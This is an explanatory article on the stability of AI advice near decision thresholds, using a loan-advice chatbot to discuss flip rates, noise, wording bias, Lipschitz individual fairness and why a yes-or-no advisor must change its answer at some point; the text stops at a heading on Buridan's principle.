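# Stability of AI advice near decision thresholds: definition, testing and training

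## What it means for advice to be stable near a threshold

The stability of AI advice near decision thresholds concerns how a language model's recommendation behaves when someone's situation is close to the point where the right answer changes. Many facts that bear on advice vary by degree, such as a credit score, an income or a blood pressure, but the advice often has only two values, such as apply or wait, see a doctor or stay at home. People near the threshold can therefore receive opposite recommendations because their scores differ by a few points, or because one of them phrased the question more casually.

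Suppose an applicant with an income of $52,000 wants to borrow $15,000 and asks a chatbot that advises on loans whether to apply now or wait. Her credit score, a number lenders use to summarise how reliably someone repays debts, is 600. The chatbot then receives the same request with a score of 601, then 602, and so on up to 640, and each time it must recommend "apply now" or "wait". Suppose too that the advice should change from "wait" to "apply now" at 620, because below that score the harm of a probable refusal outweighs the chance of getting the money.

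Each of these 41 versions is a case, meaning a set of facts the advisor has to advise on. The threshold is the score at which the recommendation changes. Sometimes a written rule sets it, as when a lender publishes a minimum score. Often nobody chose it, and someone discovers it only by trying one score after another and seeing the recommendation change at 617. A close case is one so near a threshold that a small change could alter the recommendation, such as an applicant at 619 but not one at 450.

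People bring such questions to language models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of some 639,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude, people asked what they should do, often in the form "Should I…?" Health made up 27% of these conversations and personal finance 11%. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that about one in six people in the UK with a recent legal dispute had consulted a chatbot about it. One user in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) asks chatbots whether to miss work to see a doctor about an ailment or just keep an eye on it. People with clearly serious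 or clearly trivial problems, such as crushing chest pain or a paper cut, seldom ask that. Those who ask tend to be in doubt, so an advisor probably sees a higher share of close cases than a random sample of patients or borrowers would contain, though none of these surveys measured that share.

### From facts to a recommendation

The chatbot turns the applicant's facts into an inner score before it makes a recommendation. A language model assigns every word it could write next a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes a word more probable. If the answer has to be "apply" or "wait", the inner score is the margin *m*, the logit of "apply" minus the logit of "wait". The margin is positive when "apply" is more probable, and the probability of "apply" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the chatbot's margin rises by 0.1 for each point of credit score and passes zero at 620.

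| Credit score | Margin | Probability of "apply" | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −2.0 | 12% | wait |
| 610 | −1.0 | 27% | wait |
| 619 | −0.1 | 47.5% | wait |
| 621 | +0.1 | 52.5% | apply now |
| 630 | +1.0 | 73% | apply now |
| 640 | +2.0 | 88% | apply now |

The margin and the probability both change gradually. But if the software always outputs the more probable answer, the applicant gets "wait" at 619 and "apply now" at 621, even though the probability differs by only five percentage points. Between 600 and 619, the probability rises by 36 points and the recommendation remains "wait".

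Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used this construction on synthetic mortgage applications. They forced Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to answer A for approval or B for denial, and counted an application as approved when A had the higher logit. They used the gap between the two logits to measure the model's confidence. The average gap and the approval rate both rose steadily as credit scores increased from about 600.

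A flip is a change of recommendation between two versions of a case, and the flip rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The flip rate is a poor measure of how far the inner score has moved. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) describes a medical allocation task in which models choose between Person A and Person B. When the attribute at issue was being a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability of any model but a flip rate of only 19%, because in some conditions its initial probability of choosing Person B was so far below one half that even a large increase did not bring it past that threshold. GPT-5-mini had a smaller average shift but flipped in 81% of cases.

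The margin is harder to measure in models that reason in writing before they answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the recommendation before the final word. A tester can instead run the prompt many times and count how often the model gives each recommendation.

### Three shapes of response

A response curve plots the probability of "apply now" against the credit score, with the rest of the case held fixed. The curve can be a step that is flat on both sides of a single jump, so that 600 and 615 get the same treatment and so do 625 and 640. It can also rise gradually across the range, or be erratic, with "apply now" at 612, "wait" at 616 and "apply now" again at 618.

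A software setting determines whether the loan chatbot's curve is a step or a gradual rise, even though the inner score is identical in both cases. If the chatbot always outputs the more probable answer, the curve is a step at 620. If it draws its answer at random, using the probabilities in the table, the curve rises gradually.

Research on perception has terms for describing a smooth threshold. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses one parameter for the stimulus level at which the probability of a choice reaches some value, such as 50%, and another for how sensitive the choice is to the stimulus. For the chatbot, these are the position of the threshold and the steepness of the curve around it. The same formula allows for lapses, which keep the curve from reaching 0% or 100% however clear the case becomes.

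Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that open models' answers changed in nearly a single step. They asked the models whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to score how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. The share of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model said yes reliably more often to an action scored +3 than to one scored +1. The step was low, though, with the median model accepting only about half of the helpful actions. A curve can therefore change abruptly at one point and still leave much uncertainty on both sides of it.

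Tripathy and Buckmann's applicants differed in income, loan size and the ratio of loan to property value, so their average approval rate could rise smoothly even if each applicant's rate jumped sharply at a different score. To tell whether individual rates rise smoothly or jump, we would need to plot one applicant's approval rate while changing only one fact.

An erratic curve is usually a defect. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that people expect a better fact to push a decision in one direction, but it also gives a legitimate exception, in which an exceptionally high income may go with volatile self-employment, which can lower the odds of repayment. It is hard to think of a comparable reason why a score of 616 should be worse than 612 for the same borrower, and chance is the likelier explanation. If the chatbot draws its answers at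 random from the table's probabilities, a single run at 612 and another at 628 will produce "apply now" at the lower score and "wait" at the higher about one time in ten. More runs at each score would show that the underlying curve rises smoothly.

### Noise, wording, facts and accuracy

"Is this advice stable?" covers at least four separate questions, and a good answer to one implies very little about the others.

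The easiest question to test is whether the chatbot answers the same prompt the same way twice, since any variation between identical runs is noise. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, sent each of their survey respondents' requests for advice through GPT-5.2 five times and used a second model to turn the text into numbers. The recommended share of savings in equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five runs. Most of that variation came from the advice itself, because when the second model read one fixed piece of advice five times, the standard deviation was only 1.6 points. The researchers could not turn the randomness off because GPT-5.2 does not let users set the temperature, which controls it, to zero.

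Random variation can change an AI's actions as well as its advice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reran clinical agents, which place medical orders, on identical inputs. With random sampling on, an agent built on a Llama model entered different values in 28 of the 43 groups of runs that placed orders. The code for the resource differed in 23 groups, the medication in five and the dose in three. Not every difference was a change of judgement. An agent built on a Qwen model placed certain referrals in four out of five runs but lost them in the fifth because its output was malformed.

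For the loan chatbot with random draws, two runs disagree half the time at 620 and about a fifth of the time at 600 or 640. The noise floor is the flip rate when the same prompt is run again, either unchanged or with a trivial edit such as an extra blank line. Other flip rates are hard to interpret without it.

An irrelevant change is one in wording, order, format or context that should not affect the recommendation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan application that Claude Sonnet 4 decided differently when one sentence about the applicant's religion was added. The finances were the same in both versions, but the model's written reasoning presented the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and tolerable in the other. Each version was run only once, so this flip could be noise. Across 2,500 applications, however, the flips favored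 applicants with a minority religion, whom the model approved 3.7 percentage points more often. Two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

Shifts of that size seem mild because they are averaged over everybody. Suppose casual phrasing lowers the loan chatbot's margin by 0.3, which moves its threshold from 620 to 623. An applicant at 560 or 700 gets the same recommendation as before, but applicants at 621 and 622 get the opposite one. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found this pattern in models that handle images and text, where irrelevant context mostly flipped answers whose margin was already small.

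A rise in the credit score from 612 to 628 is a relevant change when it affects which recommendation is right, and the advice should then change too. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for investment portfolios. In most of the models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the weight in predicting the recommendation, and income carried very little. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the largest of the four. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice cannot depend almost entirely on one questionnaire answer, though they do not claim to know the correct portfolio for any client.

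The response should also be proportionate, so that a two-point difference in credit score matters less than a forty-point one. Defining this exactly requires a numerical measure of how different two cases are, which is the starting point for the mathematics of similar treatment. It also helps to ask for more than a yes or no. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, prompted mid-2024 models to act as loan officers, varied the credit score from 500 to 850, and asked both whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer. The interest rate can fall slightly when the score rises slightly, whereas the approval decision has no intermediate values.

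Advice can also be judged on accuracy, meaning whether the threshold is in the right place. A single accuracy score can hide the direction of the error. On one benchmark of decisions about when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues report nearly equal scores for gemma-2-9b (0.65) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.64), using a measure that gives equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that do not. But the Gemma model rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while the Phi model calls it most of the time, often when it should not. Similarly, a loan chatbot that switches at 605 leads some people to apply and be refused, while one that switches at 635 makes some people wait unnecessarily.

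A more accurate model can also be less stable. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with physicians on triage questions, such as whether a patient needs an in-person visit. GPT-4o, now an old model, was the most accurate on the original texts, at 91.7% against 90.5% for the physicians, but it lost ten points when a rewrite made the patient's language more emotional or colloquial. MedGemma, the least accurate of the five on the original texts, never lost more than 3.6 points.

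Four imaginary loan advisors fail in different places:

| Advisor | Same prompt twice | Casual wording | Score rises from 600 to 640 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "apply now" from 635 up | same answer | same answer | switches once | 15 points too high |
| Says "apply now" from 620 up, or from 630 if the wording is casual | same answer | flips from 620 to 629 | switches once | right for formal writers only |
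| Draws at random from the table's probabilities | differs half the time at 620 | same probabilities | rises gradually | right |
| Always says "apply now" | same answer | same answer | no effect | none |

Tripathy and Buckmann tested a version of Gemma 3 from before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It approved every mortgage application regardless of risk, probably because A, the letter that stood for approval, is more common than B in its training text. It would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted changes in decision between those applications.

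## Treating similar cases similarly as a mathematical condition

A proportionate response also needs a limit on how differently two cases can be treated, based on the distance between them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed the limit that most later research starts from. Dwork and colleagues had credit card advertising in mind. A tracking network was sorting visitors to a website into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", and Capital One used a visitor's segment to decide which card to show her. They wanted to let the company look for profitable customers while guaranteeing that similar visitors were treated roughly alike.

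### The condition and its parts

A decision rule M takes a person x and returns a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. For the loan chatbot, M(x) is simply the chance of "apply now" and the chance of "wait". A distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and it is 0 when none of their differences matter. Another measure, D, gives the gap between two distributions. The rule treats similar people similarly if every pair of people satisfies

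D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This condition is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the difference between two outputs in proportion to the distance between their inputs. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) write this limit as L × d(x, y), where the constant L sets how much treatment may differ per unit of distance. Dwork and colleagues omit L because rescaling d has the same effect.

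The simplest choice for D is total variation distance, half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes a:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

Suppose one applicant's chances of being told "apply now", "wait" and "see an adviser" are 50%, 30% and 20%, and another's are 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, and the total variation distance is half their sum, or 10 points. With only two outcomes, the distance equals the difference in the chance of being told "apply now".

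Now suppose that credit scores of 615 and 625 are 0.05 apart and that L = 1. The two applicants' chances of "apply now" may then differ by at most 5 percentage points, so 40% and 45% would pass but 40% and 46% would not. If distance grows at the same rate everywhere, by 0.005 per point of credit score, we can check the loan chatbot from the previous section, whose threshold is 620:

| Pair of scores | Distance | Largest gap allowed | Gap if the chatbot draws at random | Gap if it gives the more probable answer |
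|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 610 | 0.05 | 5 points | 15 points | 0 points |
| 615 and 625 | 0.05 | 5 points | 24 points | 100 points |
| 619 and 621 | 0.01 | 1 point | 5 points | 100 points |
| 600 and 640 | 0.20 | 20 points | 76 points | 100 points |

The chatbot that draws its answer at random would satisfy the condition if L were about 5. For the chatbot that always gives the more probable answer, the chance of "apply now" jumps from 0% to 100%, which no fixed L allows if cases can be arbitrarily close together. With L = 1, that chance can rise from 0% to 100% only over at least 200 points of credit score, a much gentler slope than most people would expect of a lending adviser.

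Total variation is the same for a rise from 1% to 2% as for a rise from 50% to 51%. Dwork and colleagues also offer a measure based on ratios, the largest value of |log(P(a)/Q(a))| over all outcomes a. It is about 0.69 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. The ratio measure seems better when the rare outcome is dangerous, as when a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home.

The bound also holds for any later decision based only on the outcome. If a bank books an appointment for everyone the chatbot told to apply, the chances of getting an appointment meet the same bound. This does not cover software that reads the probabilities and gives the more likely answer.

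### Finding the best rule under the bound

A chatbot that recommends "apply now" to everyone meets the bound for any distance, because it treats everyone the same. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects using the example of a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who would have done well at college can rightly complain of unfairness. Fleisher considers the possible reply that the college has wronged them in some way other than unfairness, and answers that a notion of fairness which permits such a system would be less useful for making machine learning more ethical. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe political philosophy's distinction between comparative justice, which considers what other people get, and non-comparative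 justice, which considers only what the person herself is due. The Lipschitz bound is purely comparative, so it cannot account for the rejected applicants' complaint.

Dwork and colleagues combine the bound with a loss, a number for how bad the decision-maker considers each outcome for each person. They then look for the rule with the lowest average loss among all those that meet the bound. The average loss is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and each bound is a set of linear inequalities between them, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. But the number of inequalities grows quickly, because each pair of applicants has its own bound and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs.

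An example with two applicants shows how the bound can force wrong advice. One has a score of 610 and should wait, and the other has 630 and should apply. Wrong advice to either has a loss of 1. Without the bound, the best rule gives both the right advice, and the loss is zero. With it, their chances of being told "apply now" can differ by at most 10 percentage points, because the distance between them is 0.1. The lowest possible loss comes from any rule that makes this chance 10 points higher for the applicant at 630, such as 45% and 55%, or 0% and 10%. Averaged across the two applicants, the advice is then wrong 45% of the time. The loss function can determine which applicant gets more of the wrong advice. If wrongly telling someone to apply is twice as bad as wrongly telling someone to wait, the best rule is 0% and 10%, and the applicant at 630 is wrongly told to wait 90% of the time.

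Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, object to this use of chance. They argue that adding enough noise will make almost any rule meet the bound, but can turn it into a lottery in which qualifications are irrelevant. Chances of 45% and 55% are close to such a lottery. The objection is weaker when the two options are nearly equally good for people close to the threshold, since wrong advice then does little harm.

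Dwork and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable in a more general setting, where a rule assigns each person x to a (possibly random) member y of the same population. The loss is d(x, y), so assigning everyone to themselves would give zero loss. The proof uses the ratio-based measure for D, not total variation, and depends on the doubling dimension of the set of cases, which is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Cases that differ only in credit score have a doubling dimension of about 1, and the dimension tends to rise as more independent facts count. For every k of at least 2, Dwork and colleagues construct populations of dimension proportional to k in which every rule that meets the bound has an average loss of at least a constant times k.

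The argument works by counting. In these populations a typical person x has about 4^k neighbours within distance k, all far from one another. Suppose the rule were accurate for a good share of them. Its distribution for each of those neighbours would then put at least half its probability close to that neighbour, and the bound would force the distribution for x to put at least e^(−k)/2 of its probability there as well. These regions do not overlap, and there are so many of them that for large k the probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The theorem does not imply that every population has this problem. Dwork and colleagues also describe a rule that picks y with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), and its average loss stays below a constant when the dimension is fixed and people are not too close together. Advice that depends on many separate facts may therefore lose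 more accuracy under the bound than advice that depends on one.

### A weaker version and a stricter one

Some researchers use a looser condition with two tolerances, ε and δ. Whenever two people are less than ε apart, their outcomes must differ by less than δ. Any rule that meets the Lipschitz bound with constant L also meets this condition with δ = Lε, but a rule can meet this condition and fail the Lipschitz bound. Suppose both tolerances are 0.05, and the chance of "apply now" changes only at every tenth credit score, where it jumps by 4 percentage points. Any two scores less than 10 points apart have at most one jump between them, so the rule meets the looser condition. It fails the Lipschitz bound with L = 1, which allows a change of only half a percentage point between neighbouring scores. The looser condition still rules out a jump from 0% to 100%, and it is convenient for testing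 because a tester can decide once which pairs count as close and does not need an exact distance for each.

Neither condition requires the advice to change when the case changes. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, points out that the reasons for the bound support the reverse inequality, D(M(x), M(y)) ≥ d(x, y), equally well. He calls this the Inverse Lipschitz Condition. It requires different people to get different treatment, so a chatbot that recommends "apply now" to everyone fails it.

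The chances of a yes-or-no recommendation often cannot satisfy both an upper and a lower limit on how much they differ between cases, if both limits equal the distance between the cases. Suppose three applicants differ in different respects, one in income, one in credit score and one in loan size, so that each is 0.2 away from the other two. Their chances of being told "apply now" would have to be three numbers that are each exactly 0.2 from the other two, which is impossible. Chances of 40%, 50% and 60% work if the gaps may be anywhere from half the distance to the whole distance. Even this looser lower limit seems wrong for advice far from the threshold. Borrowers with credit scores of 450 and 500 should probably both wait, and giving the one at 500 a noticeably higher chance of being told to apply has no benefit. A lower limit makes more sense for pairs on opposite sides of the threshold.

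### When the bound gives groups equal rates

Statistical parity requires that two groups, such as men and women, get each outcome at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues found exactly how far a rule can depart from parity while meeting the bound. The largest possible departure depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other group.

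Suppose all scores lie between 550 and 700, and group S has the same distribution of scores as group T, but shifted 20 points lower. Matching the two distributions means moving each member of S up 20 points, so the earthmover distance is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. Every rule that meets the bound therefore recommends "apply now" to the two groups at rates no more than 10 percentage points apart, and at least one rule reaches the full 10. The result is exact for total variation as long as the distance between any two people is at most 1. The bound therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only when the groups are nearly alike.

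Dwork and colleagues describe a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, with nine in ten of its members in a cluster of people with low credit scores. A lender shows this cluster a worse loan offer than it shows everybody else. The bound on treating similar people differently permits this because the low cluster is far from everyone else. It would also let the lender replace the worse offer with a hostile message, which would drive away most of the minority and keep most of the other customers. But if the whole minority were in the low cluster, forcing equal rates between the groups while keeping the bound for every pair of people would leave almost no option except to treat everyone alike. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the bound within each group, dropping it between groups and imposing equal rates directly.

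They do not think equal rates are enough either. A firm could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately choose the weakest, to build a case for not hiring from that group later. The rates would be equal, but the firm would violate the bound because it would treat strong minority candidates worse than similar majority candidates.

Xu and Strohmer proved that this conflict is hard to avoid. They studied corrections that make a model's numerical predictions more equal between groups with the least loss of accuracy. Under mild assumptions, none of these corrections meets the Lipschitz bound unless the predictions were already equal between groups. The corrections change predictions by different amounts for people who have the same qualifications but belong to different groups, and the bound allows no difference at distance 0. The version with ε and δ allows some difference,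 so some of these corrections can satisfy it.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues from political and legal philosophy that individual and group fairness do not fundamentally conflict. This is compatible with the proof, which holds for a distance that ignores group membership. Someone who believes that credit scores understate how reliably one group repays could change the distance so that a member with a score of 600 counts as close to a non-member with 620. Dwork and colleagues mention this possibility.

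### Changing a protected attribute

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017, requires that a person would have had the same chance of each outcome if a protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different. Working out what else would have been different is hard, and the tester needs a structural causal model to do it. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe such a model as a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and from outside factors.

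Suppose that discrimination lowers women's pay, and that lower pay leads to lower credit scores. A woman with a score of 612 asks the loan chatbot for advice. The tester keeps her individual outside factors fixed, sets her sex to male, and recomputes her income and then her score, which becomes 630. The chatbot is counterfactually fair to her only if a man with 630 has the same chance of hearing "apply now" as she does. If d depends on the credit score alone, the Lipschitz bound allows those two chances to differ by 9 percentage points, but it requires the chatbot to treat her exactly like a man with 612. No rule can satisfy both conditions unless men with 612 and 630 get "apply now" equally often.

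Tests of language models usually take a simpler approach and edit only the attribute in the text. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, added a sentence about religion to a loan application. Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, use the same kind of edit on film recommendations and note that it is not a causal counterfactual in Kusner's sense, because nothing else about the person changes.

The edit test is a special case of the Lipschitz bound. If religion has no weight in d, two applications that differ only in religion are at distance 0 and must get identical chances. The same goes for every other irrelevant change, such as casual phrasing. A relevant change puts the two versions at a distance above 0, and that distance limits how much their chances may differ. Counterfactual fairness sets no such limit for relevant changes, so it doesn't restrict how differently a chatbot may treat two women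 whose scores are 619 and 621.

### Who sets the distance

The condition depends on d, the distance between two people, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing d or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they imagine it being public and open to revision. Where nobody knows the true distance, they would accept the best approximation that society agrees on. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that this plays down the problem. People hold several incompatible views of what makes two people similar, and some relevant qualities are subjective, so society may not agree on any approximation.

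As a partial answer, Dwork and colleagues argue that lenders and colleges already use distances, if only implicitly. A bank that relies on credit scores treats people with equal scores as alike. Publishing the distance at least lets others dispute it. This seems right, but it is a reason to publish a distance and does not help anyone choose one.

Fleisher argues that the choice of distance is a judgement about fairness. He compares two imaginary universities. One trains its admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the system predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each system can meet the bound under some distance that takes race into account. To say that only the second university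 is fair, we must first decide which uses of race are legitimate, and we can't derive that from the bound. Philosophers of law have similarly complained that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone specifies what makes cases alike. Fleisher thinks the method can be one tool among several, provided nobody mistakes it for a definition of fairness.

One might learn the distance from data by giving each fact as much weight as it has in predicting the outcome, such as repayment. Eva objects that the model supplying the weights could itself be unfair, and that testing it with the Lipschitz bound would require another distance, and so on without end. Eva also objects that several models may predict repayment equally well but rely on different facts, and each would give a different distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that people could help choose the distance that applies to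 them, but Eva replies that someone optimistic about race relations might pick a distance that does not account for the bias she suffers.

Other researchers propose estimating the distance d by asking people. *Fairness Through Awareness* already raised the question of how many pairs a panel of experts would have to judge to reconstruct the whole distance approximately. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a "fair-minded" human arbiter a limited number of questions about how far people are from a few representative individuals. Suppose the arbiter places one applicant 0.10 from a representative and another 0.13 from the same representative. If d obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the two applicants must be at least 0.03 apart. A rule that keeps their chances within 3 percentage points of each other therefore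 satisfies the condition for this pair, whatever the exact distance between them.

Even experts find it hard to put numbers on such judgements. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) therefore starts from the easier question of who should be treated like whom. Salganik and colleagues assume that judgements exist for only some pairs and train a second model to predict which other pairs are similar. Their method made outcomes more consistent on six real datasets with little loss of accuracy.

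Fleisher objects that human arbiters share biases. Averaging many judgements would remove most independent errors, but a prejudice that most arbiters have would remain and become part of the distance. He suggests checking the results against group rates, which can reveal a bias that is invisible in any single pair. He also doubts that a single number can always express similarity, because some values have no common scale. Someone torn between two very different careers usually remains torn if one of them offers slightly more money, although the extra money should settle the choice if the two had been exactly equal in value.

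Eva proposes comparing groups instead of measuring distances between individuals. His criterion is that the difference between two groups' average predicted risks should match the difference in how often the predicted event happens in them. These rates are much easier to measure than the similarity between two people, but the criterion is too weak on its own for advice near a threshold. Eva acknowledges that swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. The criterion would therefore miss an advisor who told the borrower at 619 to apply and the borrower at 621 to wait.

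Judging how similar two cases are is much easier when only one fact differs. Comparing a nurse who has steady pay and large debts with a self-employed builder who has neither requires weighing income stability against debt. If we instead compare the same borrower with credit scores of 615 and 625, we only need to decide how much ten points matter. People may still disagree about that, but they can state the disagreement as a number and see how a test's result depends on it.

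### Distances computed from text

A person who asks a chatbot for advice describes their case in prose, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two passages of prose. Recent work on recommendation systems uses embeddings to measure it. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers often compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

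*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) applies a fairness condition of the ε-δ form to language models that recommend films. If two users have similar histories but differ in a protected attribute such as gender, the embeddings of their recommendations must also be close. In the experiments, users counted as similar when their cosine similarity was above 0.9. When a recommendation was too far from those given to similar users in another group, the system added it to the model's instructions as an example to avoid.

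On a set of film ratings, the number of violations fell by 96%, from 112 to 5, but the average distance between the recommendations a user got before and after a change of gender fell by only a fifth, from 0.742 to 0.591. A count of violations, like a flip rate, depends on where the cutoff lies, so it can fall much more than the average distance does.

Wu and He set the similarity cutoff at 0.95 and steered the system's choice of each film as it built a list from a supplied set of candidates. A strict version rejected any list that was too far from those of similar users, and a soft version penalised the distance. With Llama 3.1 as the recommender, the soft version reduced the average shift from 0.701 to 0.243, while the strict version reduced it to 0.398. Wu and He explain that both versions controlled the distance between different users with similar histories, whereas the final measurement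 compared one user with an edited copy of herself. In a test with Qwen3, raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced the average shift from 0.598 to 0.474 and slightly lowered the quality of the rankings. Wu and He also caution that two similar lists may not be equally useful to their recipients.

Fayyazi and colleagues assume that the embedding model is relatively free of bias. For advice about money or health, the model must also distinguish between numbers. Suppose someone who earns £203 a week asks about a benefit that stops at £204, then asks again after a rise to £205. None of these studies tested whether the embedding would change, but Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) come close in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial texts and found that the models generally struggled to capture numerical details. Their example of a difference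 that should matter is between growth of 2% and growth of 20% in market share. A model that blurs such differences is unlikely to separate £203 from £205 reliably.

The right distance between two questions depends on the decision, so an embedding that handled numbers better would still not be enough. For this benefit, £203 and £205 are far apart because they fall on opposite sides of the eligibility limit, but for a question about a household budget they are almost the same. A general-purpose embedding assigns them the same distance in both cases. It may also place a formal and a casual version of the same question further apart than two questions that differ by £2. A bound based on that embedding would then allow advice to vary more with wording than with income, which is the reverse of what an advisor should do. Measuring the distance between recommendations is difficult for the same reason,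 since two long answers can share nearly every sentence and still end in opposite advice.

When advice depends on a few known facts, such as income, credit score or blood pressure, it is probably better to extract those values from the text and use them to compute the distance between cases. The tester then has to choose the weight of each fact explicitly, and can compare recommendations by their probabilities instead of the wording around them.

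## Why a yes-or-no answer must jump somewhere

The loan chatbot that always gives the more probable answer broke the Lipschitz bound for nearby scores on opposite sides of 620, such as 619 and 621. Moving its threshold or smoothing its inner score would not have helped. An advisor that answers only yes or no, and always gives the same case the same answer, can meet the bound only by giving everyone the same advice.

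### A chain of small steps

Such an advisor's probability of telling an applicant to apply is always either 0 or 1, so the probabilities for any two applicants differ by either 0 or 1. With L = 1, that difference can't be larger than the distance between the two cases, so applicants less than 1 apart must get the same answer.

At 0.005 per point, credit scores of 300 and 850, the ends of the usual US scale, are 2.75 apart, so the bound allows opposite answers for that pair taken alone. But 300 and 450 are only 0.75 apart, as are 450 and 600, and 600 and 750, while 750 and 850 are 0.5 apart. The applicant at 300 must therefore get the same answer as the one at 450, who must get the same answer as the one at 600, and so on up to 850.

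A larger L only shortens the steps. Cases closer than 1/L must get the same answer, so with L = 10 each step must be shorter than 20 points, and 10-point steps still link 300 to 850. Credit scores are whole numbers, so the chain breaks at L = 200, where neighbouring scores can get opposite answers. But at that point the bound no longer restricts how the chatbot treats any two people with different scores. For a quantity that can take any value, such as body temperature, no L is large enough to break the chain.

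Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved a stronger version in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. They added a fixed allowance β to the bound, so two people's chances may differ by up to L × d + β. If every case between two possible cases is also possible, a fixed rule that gives both answers still breaks this bound for any β below 100 percentage points, whatever the value of L. The pairs that break it lie just on either side of a jump.

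We can find such a pair by repeatedly halving a range of scores. If the chatbot says "wait" at 600 and "apply now" at 640, we ask it about 620. Whichever answer it gives, one half of the range still has different answers at its two ends, and we halve that one next. After at most six questions, we reach two neighbouring scores with different answers.

The proof depends on a chain of close cases, which some facts don't provide. A patient is either pregnant or not, so advice can differ between the two groups without breaking the bound. The chain also breaks if whoever sets the distance places two neighbouring cases far apart, such as incomes of £203 and £205 a week when a benefit stops at £204, because the distance then contains the jump.

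### The sorites paradox

Philosophers call this kind of chain the sorites paradox. Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, discuss a version about height. It starts from a tolerance principle, that if one man is short, a man one millimetre taller is short too. The first man in a line is short, at 1.2 metres, and each of the others is a millimetre taller than the man in front. After a thousand applications of the principle, a man of 2.2 metres counts as short.

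For a yes-or-no advisor, the Lipschitz bound means that a small enough change in the case never changes the answer. This has the same form as the tolerance principle in the sorites paradox, which says that anyone only slightly taller than a short person is also short. The sorites is a paradox because the principle seems true but leads to an obviously false conclusion. For the advisor, we can drop the principle and accept that one small step changes the advice. This is still uncomfortable, because no particular step seems important enough to justify the change.

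In 2010, Weber and Colyvan described a continuous version of the sorites paradox, without separate steps. Its tolerance principle is that whatever is true all the way up to a limit is also true at the limit. Suppose credit scores could take any value, and "wait" were right for every score below some point and "apply now" for every score above it. By the principle, both answers would also be right at the point itself, so an applicant with that score would have to get both. Dean and Sanders show that this contradiction depends on the real numbers having no gaps, which guarantees that such a point exists.

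Dean and Sanders add a "covering sorites" of their own, which is the closest to the chain proof but assumes less. The Lipschitz bound fixes one safe step size for the whole scale, while the covering version assumes only that every score has some range around it, however narrow, in which the answer stays the same. The range could be 50 points wide around a score of 500 and a millionth of a point wide near 620. By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of these ranges are enough to cover the whole scale. Ranges that overlap share an answer, so everyone again gets the same one. An advisor who gives both answers on a continuous scale therefore has at least one score with no such range around it.

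### Buridan's principle

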